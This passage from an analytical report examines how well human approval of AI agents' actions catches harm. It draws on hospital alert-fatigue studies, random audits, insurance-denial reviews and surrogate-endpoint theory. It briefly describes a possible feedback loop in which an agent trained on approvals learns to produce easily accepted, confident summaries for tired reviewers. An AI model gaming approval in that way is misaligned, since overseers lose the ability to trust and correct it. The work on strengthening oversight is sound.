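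Assessors who judged the same dismissals mostly agreed, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. That is far above the 0.52 for Turan's simulated reviewers, probably because the assessors worked from shared written criteria. An operator who wants to know whether people approve an agent's actions for good reasons could write similar criteria.

#### Appropriate dismissals without the promised follow-up

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts from 36 primary-care practices over three years. Clinicians dismissed 60.2% of the alerts. Among clinicians who had received at least 20 alerts, the researchers picked the 62 with the highest dismissal rates and drew eight dismissals at random from each. They judged 338 of these 496 dismissals (68.2%) appropriate. The rate may differ for clinicians who dismissed alerts less often.

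Some dismissals counted as "appropriate" still left patients unprotected. In 121 of the appropriate cases, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as the alert recommended, but the records showed that this happened in only 43 (35.5%). Of all 338 appropriate dismissals, the clinician's reason held up or the clinician followed through in 214, which is 43% of the original 496. An approval that depends on a later check has the same weakness. A developer may let an agent change a configuration file because she plans to test it afterwards, and then never run the test.

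The type of alert also matters. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, in the same record system. It took 200 of its 300 sampled dismissals from the heaviest overriders. According to Poly and colleagues, only 29.4% of the dismissals in that study were appropriate. Both samples lean towards heavy overriders, so the gap between 29% and 68% more likely comes from the kind of alert or the criteria for judging dismissals.

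*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found a similar contrast within two Saudi hospitals. The software generated 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years, and clinicians dismissed 95.2% of them. For inpatients, it generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Most alerts were about duplicate drugs, and two pharmacists judged 86.5% of a sample of dismissed duplicate alerts to have been dismissed appropriately. Clinicians dismissed 91.3% of alerts about existing drug allergies, but the pharmacists judged only 62.2% of the sampled dismissals appropriate. The overall dismissal rate mostly reflects the duplicate alerts, so it doesn't show that allergy alerts were more often dismissed inappropriately.

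The reasons that clinicians recorded reveal little about their thinking. They gave no reason for 37.7% of dismissals, and 68% of the 13,461 reasons they typed in were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". A company that requires users to justify each approval of an agent's action could get similar records.

#### False alerts and automatic dismissal

It is hard to tell whether reviewers dismiss alerts out of good judgement or habit. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analysed 101,492 allergy alerts from one American hospital in 2023. Prescribers dismissed 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. The researchers conclude that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely.

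This suggests that many of the dismissals were correct. But prescribers dismissed 98.9% of alerts for drugs the patient had received before and 98.8% of the rest. They dismissed 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that prescribers may dismiss most alerts automatically.

This pattern is close to the case in the override formula where *d* equals *f* and the rate gives no information about the actions under review. Alternatively, nearly all the alerts may have been false, including the severe ones, in which case careful prescribers would also have dismissed almost all of them.

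Clinicians elsewhere did dismiss fewer alerts when the stakes were higher. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that physicians in an emergency department dismissed 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. Overall, they dismissed 64% of the 102,887 alerts, which leaves more room for such a difference than a rate of 98.9% does.

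#### Whether more alerts cause more dismissals

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested two explanations for high dismissal rates. One is overload, where clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, where clinicians respond less to the same alert the longer they have been seeing it. The data came from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York and included about 1.3 million reminders for care such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

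Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Lower acceptance therefore seems more closely tied to the number of reminders per visit and their repetition than to a heavy workload or long exposure.

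The study compares clinicians with each other, so something else about those who get many reminders could explain the result. Acceptance also doesn't measure detection, because clinicians may be right to dismiss an extra reminder. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, too few to show a clear pattern.

Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share dismissed. They also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Outside prescribing, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of monitoring alerts, some of which linked frequent false alarms to reduced responsiveness.

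Together, the hospital studies are reasonable evidence that too many poor requests make people less responsive. They are much weaker evidence for a curve like Turan's, in which reliability falls by the same amount with every review.

### From dismissed alerts to patient harm

Five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues tracked whether adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by medication, followed dismissed alerts. The most detailed figures come from a 2018 study in intensive care, which found 16.5 definite or potential events per 100 inappropriate dismissals and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. In a statistical model, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate dismissal (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). Patients also stayed 2.25 days longer in intensive care.

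| Type of alert | Events per 100 inappropriate dismissals | Events per 100 appropriate dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Older patients | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |

Poly and colleagues report another study, on dose alerts alone, that found 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate dismissals and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. The remaining three studies also linked inappropriate dismissals to more events.

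These numbers are some of the best available evidence that a reviewer's decisions can be tied to injuries. They also show why the dismissal rate is a weak proxy for harm. Suppose clinicians at each of two hospitals dismiss 1,000 of 1,100 alerts, a rate of 91%, but 90% of the dismissals are appropriate at the first hospital and only 60% at the second. With the overall event rates from the 2018 study, the first hospital would have about 41 events and the second about 82.

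However, the studies compare inappropriate dismissals only with appropriate ones, not with accepted alerts, so they don't show how much harm the alerts prevented or how much more they would prevent if clinicians accepted more of them. The 2018 figures also include potential events, so some of the patients may not have been injured. Sicker patients may be more likely both to receive risky drug combinations and to suffer an adverse event whatever the clinician decides. An assessor who knows that a patient was harmed may also judge the dismissal more severely.

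### Fewer and better-chosen requests

The simplest response to reviewer fatigue is to ask less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for escalating only uncertain or higher-impact actions. Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking about every action.

People who face too many prompts may also stop answering them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because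 people don't usually report sessions that go well.

Such workarounds are common, according to Anthropic's settings data. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. An operator who adds prompts to make an agent safer may therefore end up with less review.

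Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend treating expert attention as a scarce resource. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions in context. Software can check properties that need no judgement, such as whether a payment is under the limit. The timing of a request matters too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another reason.

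But fewer requests don't guarantee good decisions. The hospital group that Slight and colleagues studied had spent years removing false alerts. The most dangerous drug combinations triggered an alert that clinicians could not dismiss without stopping one of the drugs, and the least serious produced only a passive notice. Clinicians still dismissed 60% of the alerts for combinations in between, and about a third of the sampled dismissals were inappropriate.

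A filter can also remove the wrong requests. Masud and colleagues propose using a patient's earlier tolerance of a drug to suppress allergy alerts. Poly and colleagues describe a clinician who dismissed an alert about the antibiotic vancomycin because the patient had tolerated it before, and the patient developed a severe rash. A filter based on tolerance might have hidden that alert from everyone. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, notes that tiered alerts and software that learns which alerts to suppress were feasible in single-site studies, which is weak evidence for using them everywhere.

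The evidence therefore better supports modest changes, such as removing exact repeats and combining related requests. An operator who cuts requests further should measure the detection rate before and after, because the change satisfies the cost rule only if reviewers catch enough of the problems in the remaining requests.

### Approvals kept for accountability

Some approvals are useful even if the reviewer almost never refuses. According to the Singapore Consensus, a common principle behind companies' approval features is that an agent should resume only after a human has made an explicit, recorded decision. If the airline's supervisor signs every refund above $500, the airline knows who authorised each payment and can ask her about it if a customer or auditor questions it.

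The cost rule can include this. If the record of a decision is worth *v*, escalation pays when

$$(1-p)\,d\,c_w + v > c_l$$

If the chance of an error is 10%, the reviewer catches 5% of errors, and an error costs $200, the review prevents an expected loss of only $1. A $5 review is then worthwhile only if the record is worth more than $4. That may be plausible for a large refund, but it is much less so for a command that lists the files in a folder.

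In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found some form of approval during the agent's work in 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems. Their further reason for keeping people involved is that another model can only infer what the user wants, while the user can state it directly. This supports asking the user when the instructions are ambiguous, but it is a weaker argument for prompts about routine commands, where her intent is seldom in doubt and the prompt adds to her fatigue.

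A signature from someone who didn't read the request has limited value too, because it identifies who clicked but doesn't show that anyone checked the refund. It can also shift the blame for an error onto a supervisor who had 300 requests to answer that day and no realistic chance of noticing it. An airline that wants accountability therefore has to limit the requests to the number a person can read. It should also leave these approvals out of any override rate it uses to judge the agent, since it expected a refusal rate near zero when it set the rule.

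### Loss of reviewing skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents gradually erodes a reviewer's skill at judging the work, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Unlike fatigue, this loss can't be fixed by a break. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which she observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has had when it fails.

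At the airline, the agent would take over the simple refunds that supervisors used to handle. After two years, an experienced supervisor might have forgotten some of the fare rules, and a new one might never have learned them. Both would still receive the hardest cases, because the agent escalates those.

The evidence that relying on agents erodes reviewers' abilities is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into older forms of automation, developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Those shortcuts show that the developers relied on the agent, but not that they had lost an ability. Measuring such a loss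 would require testing the same reviewers over months or years.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a longer plan is still running. This difference makes adaptation harder, but it doesn't prove that people will fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up, but this is a prediction.

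Reviewers' loss of skill could also affect the agent. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, the agent may learn to produce whatever a tired or unskilled reviewer accepts, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim. The override rate would then fall because the agent had become better at getting approval. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it in a deployed agent.

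They suggest that reviewers should regularly do the task without the agent, and record their own decision before they see the agent's. They also suggest monitoring whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time, as a sign of growing acquiescence. Disagreement would also fall if the agent improved, so review time is a useful second check. If the supervisor used to spend a minute on each complex refund and now spends 15 seconds, she may be checking less, or she may have become faster. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

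Planted test cases can distinguish fatigue from lost skill if the airline places them at different times. A supervisor who catches most of them at the start of a shift and few at the end probably needs fewer requests or more breaks. If she misses them even at the start but caught them a year ago, rest is unlikely to help, and she probably needs practice processing refunds herself.

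## Estimating harm in the actions nobody reviewed

Most of an agent's actions never reach a reviewer. Suppose the airline's agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and escalates 500. Reviewers find that 60 of the 500 were harmful, or would have been if they had gone ahead. The other 9,500 ran without review. The airline hears about a few of these later, when a customer complains or a bank reports fraud, but a lack of reports about the rest doesn't show that they were harmless.

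An action is labelled once someone has established whether it was harmful. Labels come mostly from escalations, overrides and complaints, so they cover actions that looked suspicious or had already hurt someone. The labelled actions are therefore a poor guide to the unlabelled ones.

### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers know this problem from studies of diagnostic tests. To calculate a test's sensitivity, which is the share of sick patients who test positive, they need to know which patients are sick, and that may require a biopsy. Doctors tend to order biopsies for patients who tested positive but not for most of the others. Begg and Greenes analysed the resulting error, verification bias, in 1983.

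Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients test positive and 900 test negative. All 100 positives have a biopsy, and 60 are sick. Only 90 of the negatives have one, and 5 are sick. Among patients who had a biopsy, the test found 60 of the 65 who were sick, a sensitivity of 92%. But those 90 represent all 900 negatives, so about 50 of the patients who tested negative are probably sick. The test therefore found about 60 of 110 sick patients, or 55%.

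Begg and Greenes's correction works the same way. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that, for each test result, the correction applies the disease rate among verified patients to the unverified ones. This is sound if a patient's chance of a biopsy depends only on the test result. If doctors chose the 90 patients for biopsy partly because they looked ill, 5 in 90 is too high a rate for the other 810.

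An escalation is like a positive test, and sensitivity is the share of harmful actions that the agent escalates. Escalation recall is similar, but it covers the actions that the policy requires the agent to escalate. An airline that knows of 60 harmful actions its agent escalated, and 5 more from justified complaints about actions it didn't escalate, might conclude that the agent escalates 92% of harmful actions. That estimate would have verification bias, because it omits any harmful actions that were neither escalated nor complained about.

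*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes a related problem, using bail as its example. Courts see outcomes only for the defendants judges release, and judges don't choose them at random. A detained defendant has no outcome to find, unlike a patient who tested negative, who is sick or healthy whether or not anyone checks.

The airline faces both problems. A refused refund has no outcome either, but the 9,500 unreviewed actions ran, so the airline can still investigate their effects.

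Adjusting existing labels is a weaker option. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection bias often fail on selective labels, even if the data include every relevant factor. They can fail, for example, when some kinds of case have no labels to reweight. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the core difficulty is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve. An airline deciding whether to lower its $500 limit would have this difficulty, because nearly all its labels would come from refunds above the limit.

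### A random audit of 300 actions

In a random audit, chance decides which actions someone checks, so neither the agent's confidence nor a customer's persistence affects the choice. Suppose auditors check 300 of the 9,500 unreviewed actions and find 3 harmful ones. The estimated number of unseen harmful actions is

$$\frac{3}{300} \times 9{,}500 = 95$$

With the 60 that reviewers found, the month had about 155 harmful actions, and escalation caught 60 of them, or 39%.

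The audit found only three harmful actions, so the estimated rate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the true rate were 0.2%, an audit of this size would have a 2.5% chance of finding three or more harmful actions, and if it were 2.9%, a 2.5% chance of finding three or fewer. Among 9,500 actions, the interval corresponds to roughly 20 to 275 harmful ones, so escalation caught somewhere between 18% and 75% of the harmful actions. This range is wide, but it excludes the 92% estimated from complaints.

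An audit of 1,200 actions that found 12 harmful ones would give the same estimate with an interval of about 50 to 165. The airline could reach 1,200 by auditing 300 actions a month for four months, as long as neither the agent nor its work changed much in that time.

### When the audit finds nothing

Suppose the 300 audits find no harm at all. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random audits all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that would still produce a clean audit 5% of the time satisfies

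$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 audits it gives 1%, or about 95 of the 9,500 actions. A clean audit therefore can't rule out the number of harmful actions that was the best estimate after an audit with three finds.

A small operator can't use simple random sampling to measure a harm that occurs once in 10,000 actions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the airline would have to audit 30,000 actions, more than three months of its unreviewed actions, and find no cases. An audit of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including a case. Estimating the rate would take even more work, since 100,000 audits would find about 10 cases, and the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 5 to 18.

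### Sampling by risk

Auditors can find more harm with the same effort if they concentrate on actions that look risky. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 unreviewed actions are refunds to a card the customer added the same day. The airline audits 150 of these and 150 of the other 9,000. It finds 12 harmful actions in the first sample and 1 in the second.

The raw result, 13 in 300, would suggest a rate of 4.3% and 412 unseen harmful actions. This is far too high because the sample contains too many risky refunds. To undo that, the airline weights each find by the number of actions it stands for:

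$$12 \times \frac{500}{150} + 1 \times \frac{9{,}000}{150} = 40 + 60 = 100$$

Each harmful action found in the audit counts as 1 divided by its chance of being selected. Every action needs some chance of selection, however small, because weighting cannot account for a group that the auditors never check.

The one harmful action found among the ordinary actions contributes 60 of the estimated 100, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate greatly. Whether risk sampling beats a simple random audit depends on how well the airline can recognise risk. If 80 of 95 harmful actions are among the 500 risky refunds, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) falls from about 54 with a simple random audit to 32. If the harmful actions are spread evenly, it rises to about 73, because the airline has used half its audits on 5% of the actions.

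### Correcting for what reviewers and auditors miss

The estimates so far assume that people recognise harm whenever they see it. To test this, the airline can mix test cases into the reviewers' queue, such as past frauds with the names and amounts changed. Approving a test case must have no real effect, and the airline has to leave them out of its ordinary counts.

Suppose reviewers stop 30 of 40 planted cases, a detection rate of 75%. If they never stop acceptable actions by mistake, and they found 60 harmful escalations, the estimated total is 60/0.75, or 80, so they approved about 20. With only 40 planted cases, the interval for the detection rate is 59% to 87%, which gives a corrected total of 69 to 102. If reviewers do stop some acceptable actions, the airline needs the fuller formula that subtracts the false override rate.

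The auditors need testing as well. If they recognise 80% of planted cases, their 3 finds in the simple random audit imply 3.75, which raises the estimate for the unreviewed actions from 95 to 119. Adding the 80 harmful actions that the agent escalated gives a total of about 199 for the month. The agent therefore escalated 40% of the harmful actions, and the reviewers stopped 60 (30%). Only the 40% measures the agent by itself, because the 30% also depends on the reviewers.

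This correction depends on the planted cases being as hard to spot as real fraud. If they are easier, the detection rate comes out too high and the airline underestimates what it missed. The airline also cannot borrow a rate from elsewhere. With the 13.6% from Anthropic's trial, finding 60 harmful actions would imply that 441 of the 500 escalated actions were harmful, which is hard to believe for airline refunds.

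### Harm that appears later, and harm of different sizes

A refund may look fine on the day it is issued and turn out to be fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it six weeks later. The airline should therefore keep a list of the 300 audited actions and check them again after, say, 90 days. If two more prove harmful, the estimated number of harmful actions among the 9,500 rises from 95 to 158.

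The airline can compare months only if it checks each month's sample after the same delay. If it checks its June and September samples in October, September will look safer partly because some of its disputes haven't arrived yet. If about 60% of the harm known at 90 days in past samples was visible at the first check, the airline can divide a new sample's first count by 0.6 to estimate the 90-day count until the actual count is ready.

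A count of harmful actions also gives a $20 error the same weight as a $400 error. Suppose the 60 harmful escalations would have cost an average of $800 each, or $48,000 total, while the 3 harmful actions in the audit cost $20, $50 and $400. Each audited action represents about 32 actions, so the estimated loss from unreviewed actions is about $15,000. Escalation then caught 39% of the harmful actions, but those accounted for 76% of the money at risk.

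A single error can change that result greatly. If the $400 error had been a leak of customer records that cost $10,000, the estimated unseen loss would be about $319,000, and escalation would have caught only 13% of the money at risk. Random audits are poor at measuring a total that depends on a few very large losses. The airline would do better to check every action that could leak records, giving each a weight of 1, and sample the rest at random.

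Auditors can grade the severity of harms that have no price, but a grade of 1 for a privacy breach and 0.25 for a rude message implies that four rude messages are as bad as one breach. If the airline publishes a weighted total, readers also need the count in each grade so they can apply their own weights.

### Appeals against health-insurance denials

American health insurance is a large, real example of selective checking. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare coverage mostly to older Americans, require approval (prior authorization) before they will pay for some treatments. If a plan refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal. As with complaints about an agent, the decision is reviewed again only because someone objected.

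*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, gives national figures for 2024. The counts of appeals and reversals below are calculated from its percentages.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
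| Denials appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Denials fully or partly overturned | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |
| Denials not appealed | about 3.6 million | 88.5% of denials |

Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all their denials, at least in part. The 80.7% reversal rate may not hold for the other 3.6 million denials, which were not appealed. Based on the appeals data alone, the share of all denials that an appeal would overturn could be anywhere from 9%, if none of those 3.6 million would have been reversed, to 98%, if all of them would have been.

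The lack of an appeal is weak evidence that an insurance denial was right. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the unappealed denials sounder on average, but many patients don't know that they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). The article describes a woman whose insurer repeatedly refused to cover a liver transplant and relented after a company that uses AI to write appeal letters helped her.

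An overturned denial wasn't necessarily a mistake either. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied. Similarly, an airline that pays a refund after a customer sends a missing receipt shouldn't automatically count the agent's first answer as an error.

#### The 2025 figures

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67% of the denials that were appealed. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier denial rate of 7.7% and overturn rate of 80.7%, so they don't show that denials rose or that appeals succeeded less often.

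The 2025 averages cover six insurers and weight each by its number of members, not its number of requests. This gives more influence to insurers that receive few requests per member, which can by itself raise the average denial rate. In 2024, UnitedHealth received only 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8% of requests, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate from these figures how many denials went unchallenged.

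The overturn rate also depends on the appeals process. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF reports that federal inspectors suggested this may make plans review the first appeal more carefully. Overturn rates were 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Affordable Care Act's federal marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review. An AI agent's operator could likewise change its own reversal rate by making appeals easier or having a different team decide them.

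Researchers can't use the published figures to correct for the selection by matching appealed and unappealed denials of the same kind. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* explains that insurers combine all services except drugs and don't have to give their reasons for denials.

#### A random audit of denials

Government inspectors have done the kind of audit that can answer the question. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), they drew a random sample from all the denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, including those nobody had appealed. After exclusions, the sample contained 247 prior authorization denials.

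Experts in medical billing checked each case against Medicare's rules. When a rule depended on medical need, a doctor read the records, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before a denied service counted as necessary. The inspectors sampled a smaller share of denials from the insurers with the most, to avoid overburdening them, then weighted the results. Each case from the two largest insurers represented about 104 denials, compared with about 21 for the nine smallest insurers.

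The inspectors estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). That same year, plans overturned more than 80% of appealed denials. An appeal can bring new evidence, while the inspectors mostly judged what was already on file. Still, applying the appeals figure to all denials would have overstated this kind of error about sixfold.

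In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials. If that share also held for these insurers in the week audited, appealed cases could account for at most 7.5 percentage points of the 13.3% of denials that the audit found met the coverage rules. Between about 6% and 14% of unappealed denials would then have met the rules, before allowing for sampling error. That range is far narrower than the range from the appeals data alone.

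Appeals did not correct most of the errors either. That week, insurers denied about 1,631 requests that met the coverage rules, and within three months they had reversed an estimated 343 of those denials, or 21%. The Inspector General excluded a few other reversals that insurers made while preparing files for the audit, because the audit may have prompted them.

Even this careful audit could not settle cases where the policy was unclear. Some insurers had added their own medical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether the regulator would consider every resulting denial improper. The 13.3% figure is therefore for denied requests that met Medicare's rules, and some of those denials may have been permissible.

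### The cost of an audit

Careful audits cost more per case than approval prompts. Suppose an audit costs $20, because someone has to trace what happened after the action, and an approval costs $5. Auditing 300 actions a month would then cost $6,000. Putting a prompt on all 9,500 unreviewed actions would cost $47,500 and make customers wait.

Unlike an audit, a prompt can stop harm before it happens. If 95 of the 9,500 actions are harmful and reviewers stop 60% of them, the prompts prevent 57 harmful actions at a cost of about $830 each. If reviewers are tired and stop only 5%, the prompts prevent about 5 at $10,000 each.

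Universal prompts can be a much worse measure of harm than the audit, because tired reviewers refuse almost the same number of actions however many are harmful. With a detection rate of 5% and a false override rate of 1%, they would refuse about 99 actions in a month with 95 harmful actions and about 95 in a month with none.

The audit can also show whether the prompts are worth buying. With a detection rate of 60% and between 20 and 275 unseen harmful actions, each prevented harm would cost between about $290 and $4,000. Prompts on every action would therefore waste money if a typical harmful action costs the airline $100, but would be worth buying if it costs $5,000. If the typical loss is between about $290 and $4,000, a larger audit is worth considering before the airline commits to $47,500 a month.

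An operator can make an audit cheaper by using expensive experts only where they are needed. The Inspector General's full sample had 430 cases, including refused payments. A doctor reviewed 162 of them, and the billing experts' review settled the other 268. The airline could have a clerk check all 300 actions against the booking records and pass the doubtful ones to a fraud specialist. It would also need to send the specialist a few randomly chosen actions that the clerk had cleared, to find out what the clerk misses.

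## How the rates compare with measured harm

An airline that audits its agent can compare the audit's estimate of harm with the override rate to check whether the rate, which is easier to obtain, could replace the estimate. To do so, the rate would have to be higher for agents that do more harm. This relationship would also have to hold after a change of software or reviewers, because that is when the airline is most likely to consult the rate. Finally, one ruinous error would have to raise the rate more than several trivial ones.

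### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem in clinical trials. A trial's true endpoint is an event that matters to patients, such as death. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in its place because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain.

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports a trial in which 63 patients taking either of two drugs that suppress skipped heartbeats died, compared with 26 in the matching placebo group. In the 1980s, doctors had expected such drugs to save lives, because they knew that heart-attack survivors with many skipped heartbeats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Many thought the benefit so obvious that a trial would be unethical, according to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). By the time of the trial, more than 200,000 Americans a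 year had been taking drugs of this kind.

Skipped beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, but that was not enough to make skipped beats a valid surrogate. As Fleming and DeMets argue, a surrogate has to predict how a treatment changes the true endpoint, which is a much stronger requirement than correlating with it.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, made the requirement precise. Under his definition, a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. He gave two conditions for this, in terms of event rates over time. For a single action by an agent, a simplified version is

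$$P(H \mid S, X) = P(H \mid S)$$

$$P(H \mid S) \neq P(H)$$

Here *H* is whether the action causes harm, *S* is whether a reviewer overrode it, and *X* is the version of the agent. The first condition requires that every version have the same chance of causing harm among overridden actions, and likewise among actions that weren't overridden. This is much harder to meet than the second condition, which requires only that overrides carry some information about harm.

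Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the particular treatments being compared. Blood pressure may work as a surrogate for comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, an override rate could be a good way to compare two versions of an agent if they differ only in how well they calculate large refunds, but a poor way if they also differ in what they do without asking.

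Whether lowering cholesterol reduces overall mortality depends on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Judged by cholesterol alone, all these treatments would have seemed beneficial.

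The choice of what to count also matters. Prentice discussed using "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials. The definition has to be broad enough that cancers outside it are rarely fatal, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women inside it have the same risk of dying. An airline has the same difficulty in defining an override. Counting only refused payments may miss serious errors, but also counting every corrected spelling mistake will mix events with very different risks.

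Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) point out that Prentice's conditions are hard to verify. To check the first one, an airline needs good data on harm from both versions, but it hoped to avoid collecting that data by using the override rate.

### A lower override rate with more harm

Suppose the airline updates its agent. The new version calculates large refunds more accurately but is more likely to send small refunds to a card the customer has just added. Each version takes 10,000 actions, of which 1,000 require a supervisor's approval. Supervisors stop 60% of the bad actions they see and never refuse a good one.

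| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions put to supervisors | 100 | 50 |
| Bad actions refused | 60 | 30 |
| Override rate per prompt | 6% | 3% |
| Bad actions approved | 40 | 20 |
| Harmful actions nobody reviewed | 30 | 90 |
| Total harmful actions | 70 | 110 |

The override rate halves while the number of harmful actions rises by 57%. The extra harm comes from small refunds that never reach the supervisors. Fatigue doesn't explain it, because the supervisors are just as attentive as before. Among the actions they see, the override rate is a good proxy for harm, since the harm they let through also halves.

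Prentice's first condition fails here because the harm rate still depends on the version after we account for overrides. Refused actions do no harm under either version, but 0.70% of the other actions are harmful under the old version and 1.10% under the new one.

The airline would probably notice the fall in refusals but not the rise in the share of harmful actions. A fall from 60 refusals to 30 in 1,000 prompts is unlikely to be chance. But if the airline audited 300 of the actions that went ahead under each version, it would expect to find about two harmful ones under the old version and three under the new. It would need to audit roughly 8,800 actions under each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

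Whether the update made things worse also depends on severity. If each bad refund that a supervisor approves costs $800 and each unreviewed harmful one costs $400, the total loss rises from $44,000 to $52,000. If the unreviewed ones cost only $100 each, the loss falls from $35,000 to $25,000, even though the number of harmful actions increases. The override rate falls from 6% to 3% in both cases.

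### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars provide a long public record of something close to an override rate. From 2014, California required companies testing the cars on public roads to report each year how often the autonomous mode "disengaged". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition, under which a disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode because of a detected failure, or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For driverless cars, it was a deactivation required for safety.

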